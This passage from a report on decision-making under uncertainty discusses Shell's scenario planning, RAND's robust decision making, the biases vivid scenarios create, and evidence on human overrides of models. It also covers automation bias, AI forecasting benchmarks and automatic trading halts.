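In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and imposed an embargo, and oil prices roughly quadrupled. Shell's team had correctly identified that exporters might limit supply for political reasons rather than because oil was running out. But the crisis came two years before the date in the scenario (Turnbull, 2022, *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*). Prices also rose much further than the team had imagined. The highest price in its January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel (Jefferson, 2022, *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*). A year later the official price of Gulf crude was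 $11.65.

Expecting higher oil prices didn't always lead Shell to a good decision, either. Its early scenarios suggested that high prices would favour coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 it bought half of a company that was developing a new type of reactor. It gave up its share in 1981, after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices.

Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, says that Wack and Newland also paid too little attention to the growing risks in the Middle East before the Iranian revolution of 1979, and were slow to prepare for the later collapse in oil prices. He isn't neutral, since he had suspected from 1976 that the Shah of Iran would fall and had persuaded only one member of the team. The editors' introduction to Wack's article gives Shell more credit, saying that in 1981, after war broke out between Iran and Iraq,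 other oil companies built up stocks while Shell sold its surplus before prices fell. Both accounts may be right, because different parts of Shell had their own scenarios. In November 1979 its European organisation issued one that Jefferson had worked on, in which prices rose sharply and then fell. He says he used it in 1981 to talk Shell's refining planners out of an expansion.

Shell (2013) says its scenario team dared managers to "think the unthinkable". Wilkinson, a former Shell scenario planner, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving member of the operation and found no solid examples of Shell anticipating events better than other companies. They think scenarios about a particular project or country led directly to better decisions, but global ones helped only indirectly. Turnbull adds that other oil companies had also warned governments of shortages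 before the crisis. Among historians, Bretton Fosbrook has questioned whether the scenarios changed Shell's strategy at all, while Turnbull finds evidence in Wack's papers that they did influence the company.

### Running a plan through thousands of futures

Shell's method relied on a few people to imagine the right handful of futures, while *robust decision making*, a method from the US research organisation RAND, uses a computer to examine thousands. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which actions taken now would serve people's long-term interests across many plausible futures, rather than trying to predict which future will occur. Lempert (2025) argues in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that searching for predictions can even be dangerous on problems like climate change.

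RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a four-step cycle. Planners first agree on their goals, the actions open to them, their uncertainties and a model that connects these. They then run a plan through the model hundreds or thousands of times, with different values for the uncertain quantities each time. Next, they search the results for the conditions in which the plan fails. Finally, they compare the costs and benefits of possible changes, revise the plan and start again.

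Suppose the manufacturer tests its second-supplier plan in 10,000 futures, varying how long a supply cut lasts, how much the second supplier delivers, and the level of demand. The plan fails, losing more than 5 million, in 1,200 of them. A search program looks for a short description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes. It selects futures in which the cut lasts more than 60 days and the second supplier delivers less than half of what the manufacturer ordered. The plan fails in 900 of the 1,000 futures that fit this description (90%), and these make up 75% of all failures.

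The planners can now ask whether the second supplier would still deliver during a long supply cut. It might not if both suppliers ship through the same port. The manufacturer could look for a supplier that uses another route, test the new plan on the same 10,000 futures, and compare the extra cost with the number of failures it avoids. It shouldn't treat the 1,200 failures as a 12% chance of failure, though, because the program spread the futures evenly across the possible values, regardless of which are more likely.

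Robert Lempert and David Groves applied the method to a water agency in southern California in *Identifying and Evaluating Robust Adaptive Policy Responses to Climate Change* (2010). In their simulation, the agency's plan led to high costs if rainfall declined sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain refilled the local aquifer. Allowing the agency to adjust the plan as conditions changed eliminated 72% of the high-cost outcomes. Also storing groundwater and recycling water sooner raised that to more than 80%. These simulated results don't measure how much money the agency has actually saved.

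As with any simulation, generating more futures doesn't help with something the model leaves out. Shell had this problem with the large model of world energy it built for its 2007 scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers list three events from the next few years that didn't fit the model: the 2008 financial crisis, the boom in US shale gas, and Germany's decision to move to renewable energy faster after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. The model was still useful, because Shell had used it to trace how a deep recession would affect energy. That work made the planners' recession scenarios more credible when they showed them to executives within days of the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

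### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

The clearest evidence on planning with scenarios comes from experiments, because we can't know how Shell would have done in the 1970s without them. People tend to be overconfident when they estimate an unknown quantity, and give ranges that are too narrow. Paul Schoemaker reported in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) that business students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. This is an improvement for people who start out overconfident, but a range can also be so wide that it almost always contains the right answer and is no help to a planner.

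In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested how scenario planning affects decisions. They found that it improved the quality of decisions and reduced the framing effect, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are presented as losses instead of gains. But the experiment used a business case, so it couldn't show whether the participants would have made more money or avoided a disaster.

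Research on real companies has the opposite weakness, because it measures actual results but can't isolate their cause. René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum assessed how well large firms prepared for the future in 2008, and reported in *Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance* (2018) that the well-prepared firms were 33% more profitable than average in 2015. Scenario planning may have contributed, but well-managed firms are probably more likely both to prepare for the future and to make money. The comparison also covers preparation of every kind, so it doesn't separate the effect of scenario planning from that of other methods.

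Many firms develop scenarios and then ignore them. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Wade and colleagues on the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Many of these companies treated climate scenarios as "box-ticking". Most gave little detail about their assumptions or how the scenarios affected their strategy, and only some could point to a specific change in investment or risk management. Because the companies chose their own methods, they could also pick scenarios that made them look good.

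Chermack and colleagues also describe a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center, which manages US human spaceflight. In 2005 its new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a planning team wrote three scenarios. In one, the center brought together the work of commercial and international partners. Many of the center's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they replaced the scenarios with their own, which kept the old assumptions. In 2020 a private company, SpaceX, flew NASA astronauts to the International Space Station. By then the center had adopted much of the rejected idea and formed partnerships with industry. One of the researchers who studied the case, who had worked at NASA for more than thirty years, credits the scenarios with starting this change. But the center might have been forced to work with private companies anyway.

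Most companies have trouble turning scenarios into decisions, according to the magazine strategy+business. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, report that Shell's later scenarios had much more effect than the early ones, even though they may have been less farsighted, because senior leaders took more ownership of them. Ownership wasn't enough by itself, and Shell also had to train staff and redesign its planning system. A smaller firm could start by requiring someone to write down, before each scenario exercise ends, which plan it will change or why it won't change any.

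### Why a detailed future can seem too likely

A good scenario is detailed enough for people to imagine living through it, but that detail can distort their judgement. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. Yet the second group's typical estimate was about three times the first group's, according to *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

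The psychologist Philip Tetlock describes a related problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). After experts in his scenario exercises imagined in detail how various outcomes might come about, such as the break-up of Canada, they judged those outcomes more likely. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes then added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger among open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, apparently because they could see how almost any story might come true.

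This could easily change the manufacturer's decision. Suppose its planners put the chance of a supply cut at 8%, which favours following the forecast. They then write three vivid scenarios and estimate the chance of a war at 7%, an export ban at 6% and a port closure at 6%. If no two of these can happen in the same year, their chances add up to 19%, and the buffer now looks best, even though nothing has happened to justify the change.

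The 8% estimate may have been wrong if the planners had forgotten about export bans until someone wrote the scenario. The contradiction shows only that they need to re-examine their estimates. They could check how often each kind of event has happened in the past, and make sure that the chances of all the possible futures, including a calm year, add up to 100%. They could also avoid discussing probabilities while writing scenarios, and ask someone who didn't take part to estimate them afterwards.

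### Forecast questions for each scenario

*A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), by J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock, proposes a way to combine scenarios and forecasts. Planners write several scenarios, then work out what people would see early on if the world were moving towards each one. They turn these signs into questions with a deadline and a clear answer, and ask forecasters for probabilities. These probabilities indicate which scenario is becoming more likely.

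The manufacturer might ask whether the country that makes its parts will require export licences by the end of June. Suppose its planners think the chance of a supply cut later in the year is 8%. They also judge that the government would introduce licences first in 60% of the futures that contain a supply cut, but in only 10% of the others. If it does introduce them, the chance of a supply cut rises to

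(0.08 × 0.6) / (0.08 × 0.6 + 0.92 × 0.1) = 34%

This is well above 17%, so the manufacturer should build up a buffer if it still has time. If June passes without licences, the chance falls to just under 4%, and the manufacturer can keep following the forecast. The 60% and 10% are guesses too, but the planners can vary them. If licences were introduced in 30% of the other futures instead of 10%, the chance of a supply cut would rise to only 15%, which is below 17% and so favours the second supplier.

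Forecasters can also learn from this kind of question because they get most of the answers within months, whereas they may never find out whether 8% was a good estimate of the chance of a supply cut in a particular year. But someone who forecasts export licences and shipping costs well may be unable to forecast a war, and a shock without early signs will still come as a surprise.

### Language models in scenario work

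Besides drafting scenarios, language models can suggest early signs to watch for and play the part of governments or competitors. Evidence that this leads to better decisions is still scarce. In their introduction to a leading management journal's 2026 special issue on scenario planning, Chermack and colleagues say that several papers about AI were submitted but did not pass review. The four articles they preview are about other subjects.

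A related experiment suggests being cautious about asking a model to play several people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth, Anthony Corso and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a war game about a US-China crisis. The models' overall choices were broadly similar to those of the human teams, but sometimes more aggressive. When a model simulated a discussion among players, the players agreed far too readily. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Newer models may do better, but a firm should check. Wack's analysis of the oil market worked because he saw that Iran and Saudi Arabia wanted different things, and a simulation whose characters all end up agreeing would not have shown that.

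Language models could also worsen the problem Tetlock found, since they can produce a detailed and convincing account of any future in seconds. A firm could test this on its own planners by giving half of them a one-line description of each future and the other half a full page written by a model, then comparing the probabilities the two groups assign. If the second group's numbers are consistently higher, the firm should collect its probability estimates before anyone reads the stories.

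## Dividing decisions between people and models

Many of the safeguards described so far rely on a person to step in when a model goes wrong, such as a risk manager who investigates an alarm or a lender's staff who take over applications. This helps only if people do better than the model in the cases they take over, and the evidence that they do is weaker than most managers would expect.

### The case against human judgement

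In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, for example about which students would do well or which prisoners would break parole. In nearly every study, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

William Grove and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2000 after combining 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on how the researchers counted, the formula was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and interviewing the people they were judging seemed to make experts do worse.

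Inconsistency explains part of the gap. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had used a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements and found that it was usually more accurate than the psychologist it was modelled on. The formula contained no extra knowledge, but it always gave the same answer for the same scores.

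The conditions in these studies favor formulas, because the cases are numerous and similar and the relationships are fairly stable. The studies therefore don't show that a formula would beat an expert after a regime change. Even so, their results mean that a firm needs a specific reason, beyond long experience, to expect its staff to beat a model.

### Broken legs

Meehl described one such reason himself. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but a colleague knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The colleague should ignore the formula, because broken legs are too rare for it to include and the effect of this one is obvious. A supply planner who hears that a customer's factory has burned down has the same kind of knowledge, as did bankers in 2020 who knew that governments were about to send people money.

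Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that people tend to see too many "broken legs", or facts that seem to justify overruling a model. Suppose a lender's model makes 1,000 decisions, and in 20 of them the staff know a fact that should reverse the result. They overrule the model in 16 of those cases, but also in 5% of the other 980, where the model was right. That makes 16 useful overrides and 49 harmful ones, so for the overrides to save money overall, the average useful one has to save more than three times what the average harmful one costs. If the staff wrongly overruled only 1% of the other cases, it would have to save only about 0.6 times that cost.

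### When to trust an expert's intuition

An expert may also sense that something is wrong without being able to say why. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition misleads people, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The situation must contain regular signs of what will happen next, and the expert needs long practice at reading those signs, with quick and clear feedback. They considered confidence a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition that meets neither condition.

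Bankers get very little practice handling financial crises. At the typical OECD rate of one crisis every 43 years, 39% of bankers with forty-year careers would see no crisis in their own country, and 76% would see at most one.

Some parts of a crisis are more familiar than others. A grid controller regularly deals with failed power plants and may be good at judging how long one will take to restart. But they have probably never had to restart thirty at once while the gas supply was failing.

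### What happened when planners changed forecasts

The best field evidence on overrides comes from supply planning, where staff change thousands of computer forecasts and soon learn what customers bought. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. In three of the four companies, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often reduced accuracy. Planners also did better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it.

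An earlier paper on the same companies, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives the average errors as a percentage of actual demand. The last column shows the error from using the previous period's demand as the forecast.

| Planners' change | Model's forecast | After the change | Previous demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 39.8% |
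| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 27.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 24.5% |

The manufacturers' planners cut the average error by more than 40% when they lowered a forecast, but increased it by more than a third when they raised one. A minority of large mistakes probably caused most of that increase, because the median error for raised forecasts fell slightly. Across all the changes, the average error fell by 3.6 percentage points. It would have fallen by about 9 points if the planners had made the same downward changes but never raised a forecast.

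The retailer's planners look much worse, partly because they often weren't trying to predict the most likely level of demand. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) explains that they often raised a forecast to a level that demand would rarely exceed, so that shops wouldn't run out. This was a sensible aim, but nobody had decided how rare shortages should be, and other managers could easily have mistaken the raised forecast for the most likely level. Even when the planners lowered a forecast, repeating the previous week's demand would have been more accurate, so some of their apparent skill came from correcting a poor model.

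Small changes to forecasts often do harm because people find explanations for random movements. Fildes and Goodwin saw some changes so small that planners seemed to make them just to show they were doing their job. In a 1995 experiment by Joa Sang Lim and Marcus O'Connor, people kept changing forecasts even though a display showed that this was costing them money. Planners need more courage to make a large change, so they are more likely to have reliable information when they do. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast by more than the median amount, they chose the right direction 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller increases.

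Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, later analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, and large downward changes again did well. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the model lacked, though using such information is the main argument for letting them change forecasts.

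These studies cover mostly ordinary trading, so they provide little evidence about shocks. They suggest that planners might adjust forecasts fairly well for a slump, which calls for a large cut, and less well for a surge in demand. But planners' optimism about a sales promotion may reveal little about how they would respond to a freeze or a war.

### When people and AI decide together

A firm can also show a person the model's answer and let them make the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, most of which used this arrangement. It measured differences with *Hedges' g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. On average, people did much better with AI than without it (g = 0.64), but the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better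 (g = −0.23).

The combination beat both people and the AI where people were the better of the two (0.46), but adding a person made the results worse where the AI was better (−0.54). One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People scored 55% on the reviews and the combination 69%, while on the birds people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to ignore the AI.

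*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers, found much the same pattern for generative AI. People did better with AI than without it (0.53), but people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure is less certain. Combinations did better when the person and the AI did different parts of the task, although other differences between the experiments could explain this. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage, so the data may also contain errors.

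Both analyses use a slightly unfair comparison, because they judge the combination against whichever of the person and the AI turned out to be better. A firm entering a new regime doesn't know which that will be, so it might accept slightly worse results on ordinary days in return for some protection if one of them fails. The amount of protection depends on how often the two fail together. Suppose a model misses 10% of bad loans and a reviewer misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, 3% of bad loans get past both. If the reviewer misses every bad loan that the model misses, 10% get past both, the same as with the model alone.

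People and models may make the same mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and AI judgements may be correlated because both rely on the same data and conventional assumptions. In 2021, Liu and colleagues tested people and AI together on three difficult tasks, using cases unlike the AI's training data. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the combination did no better than the AI alone.

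### Accepting too much, then too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people who had an automated aid for a simulated flying task were less likely to notice problems the aid missed than people who had no aid. Generative AI can have a similar effect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants tackled a task just beyond the AI's abilities. Those who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those who did not.

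*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns against treating the length of a language model's reasoning as evidence that its forecast is good, so a long explanation shouldn't reassure the user much.

People make the opposite mistake, called *algorithm aversion*, when they reject a model that is better than their own judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched a model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In 2018 the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts, even slightly.

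A shock could lead to both mistakes in turn. After five calm years, a lender's staff might approve whatever the model recommends, including the first bad loans of a recession. Once they see the losses, they might reject its advice for months, even after retraining has made it more accurate than they are.

### AI against the best human forecasters

Most people in these experiments were not exceptional forecasters. On some tests, AI has recently caught up with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

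The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best model in an earlier round had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One, from the startup Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms.

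The superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that those in the comparison worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts. It also asks whether the AI systems just copy the market prices they see, since an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, that none of ForecastBench's 527 entrants reliably beat the prices. Those entrants include the superforecasters' median forecast, so the finding doesn't favour people over AI systems.

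Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives bots and professional forecasters the same questions at the same time, so it doesn't rely on an old baseline. In its early 2026 tournament, a team of ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the best bots on 99 questions. The bots' average score against the professionals was −1.25, where zero is a tie, up from −20 in the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 gap was small enough to be chance, but nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in that tournament.

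On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning bot's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, though, and the cup covers only four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with a rival AI company compares such results to exhibition matches.

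AI therefore seems about as good as the best human forecasters on short-term questions, and it is far quicker and cheaper. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The speed matters in a crisis, when a firm may not have a week to wait. An AI forecasting company's co-founder says in the Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy.

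### Do these results cover rare shocks?

Tournaments contain few shocks. A Metaculus Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Even if each of the 99 questions in the spring comparison had been about a separate disaster with a 1% chance of happening, there would have been a 37% chance that none happened.

Brier scoring also barely penalizes forecasters for treating small probabilities as zero. If an event has a 5% chance, a forecaster who says 5% has an expected score of 0.0475, and one who says 0% has an expected score of 0.0500. The difference is an eighth of the gap that once separated the best model from the superforecasters.

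In its standard instructions, Metaculus reminds its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This is good advice for most questions, and sometimes even in a crisis. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, futures traders swung towards betting that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. But they were forecasting the response to a shock that had already happened, and the same habit could make it harder to foresee the next bank failure.

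Stress tests and scenario plans need conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to loan defaults if a major bank failed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when an institute tested them about a year ago. The institute expects to have a better measure within months.

There isn't much evidence about how well people forecast rare shocks either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 it could assess their accuracy on 38 near-term questions, and the two groups did about equally well, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

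Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, came closer to testing language models on shocks by studying trends that grow faster and faster and then break. In one test, they simulated 50 epidemics, showed each model the rising part as unlabelled numbers, and asked for a range of possible future values. Across 27 models, the more capable ones tended to be less accurate (the rank correlation between general ability and accuracy was −0.62). When growth was steady before a sudden fall, more capable models tended to be more accurate (+0.61).

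The same pattern appeared in Covid cases, US house prices after 2005 and episodes of hyperinflation. The researchers had picked those examples because the trend broke, but they also found the pattern in 1,339 measles records that they hadn't picked for that reason. More capable models forecast measles better two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead.

A lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the result. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast late-1980s Brazilian prices, it mentioned that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation but still continued the trend. Its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. Telling the models what the numbers represented removed the problem for Covid but made no difference for hyperinflation.

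Yes-or-no questions, which many tournaments use, can hide this error. A forecast that prices will pass a certain level earns the same score whether the model's predicted price is just above that level or a million times higher. When Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts at a single threshold, more capable models no longer looked worse.

The errors came mainly from the top of the forecast range, which more capable models pushed up with the trend, while the bottom changed much less. So the finding should worry a company that buys houses because it expects prices to keep rising more than a lender that wants to know how far they could fall. In most of these tests, the models had only the numbers, without news or much time to reason. The paper also doesn't compare them with people, who may extrapolate just as badly.

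*LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks* (2026) tested early warnings of extreme losses in shares popular with small investors. For Nokia, warnings came before 52% of these losses, but only 8.8% of the warnings were right, compared with about 6.3% for random warnings.

Asking both people and AI may not solve the problem, because both can be wrong in the same direction. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. None of these results shows whether a firm should trust people or AI in a rare shock.

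### Designing an override

Without that evidence, a firm has to decide who can overrule the model, and when, largely by considering what each kind of mistake would cost. It can start by making cautious overrides easier than risky ones. For example, any trader could cut a position below the size the model recommends, but exceeding that size might require approval from two managers whose bonuses don't depend on the trade. The firm will lose some profit when the caution turns out to be unnecessary. For a grid operator, the cautious override is usually to order more reserve capacity than the model recommends.

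A person who overrides a model should name a fact the model doesn't have and estimate how much it changes the outcome. "The port has closed, so a third of this month's parts won't arrive" is a good reason to override a supply forecast, but "the forecast looks high" is not. Setting a minimum size for overrides would prevent most of the pointless ones. To reduce automation bias, reviewers could write down their own estimate before they see the model's. An experienced controller who feels something is wrong but can't say why could still make a cautious override that expires after a day unless someone finds evidence for it.

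Every override also needs a deadline and a default. If a grid operator's staff must order reserve capacity by noon and can't agree, the rule might be to order the larger amount. The firm also needs enough staff to review cases. If a lender's tool refers 100 applications a day for human review and each takes 20 minutes, about five people can do the work. If a recession raises the number to 1,500, the lender needs about seventy. It won't find them in a week, so it should decide beforehand which loans it would stop offering.

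Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording the reason for every change and reviewing large errors afterwards. In their survey, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively. As with overlays, the firm should keep the forecasts from before and after the change, and record who made it and what happened. It should also record overrides that staff considered but rejected, because otherwise it can't tell whether they are too reluctant to override the model.

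Even with good records, a firm needs many overrides before it can tell whether they improve the forecast. If 60% of them do, it needs about 150 to have an 80% chance of showing that they do better than a coin toss. A supply planner might make that many in a month, but no bank will make 150 separate overrides in financial crises.

Rehearsals can partly fill the gap by providing the quick, clear feedback that real crises don't. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while taking away the routine work that kept them in practice. Airlines have pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators for this reason. A few times a year, a lender could run a copy of its system, plant bad decisions among the good ones, and count how many bad ones its staff catch and how many good ones they reject. It could also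 switch the copy off for a day to test whether its staff can still assess loans without it. Rehearsals only cover failures that somebody has thought of.

### When there is no time for a person

People can't review the decisions of a program that trades thousands of times a second, but they can set limits for it in advance. The program's controls can reject any order that is too large or too far from the last price, and stop all trading once losses reach a set amount. People then decide when trading can restart.

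On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm without such a limit, sent millions of unintended orders into the market in about 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight had relied on staff watching a screen to monitor its positions, and had no automatic control to stop trading when those positions exceeded its capital limits.

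Automatic halts cost money when they are false alarms. Suppose a firm's trading program stops for the rest of the day after losing 2 million, and ten unnecessary stops a year each cost 50,000 in lost profit. The total is 500,000 a year, so the halt is worth having if it reduces the yearly chance of losing 50 million by more than one percentage point. A halt can also leave a trade half finished, for example when the firm has bought shares but not yet sold the futures that would protect them. The firm therefore needs a separate rule for whether to keep or close open positions.

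Exchanges use halts too. During a sudden fall in US markets on 6 May 2010, trading in the main share-index futures halted automatically for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. The halt apparently gave buyers time to return, though it was far too short for a committee to discuss what to do.

China had a worse experience in January 2016 with a new rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On both 4 and 7 January, prices fell 5%, trading paused, and the fall reached 7% soon after trading resumed. One plausible explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the 7% limit closed the market. The regulator suspended the rule that week. A firm's own limits are less likely to cause such a rush if other traders don't know them, but many firms with similar limits could still stop buying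 at the same time.
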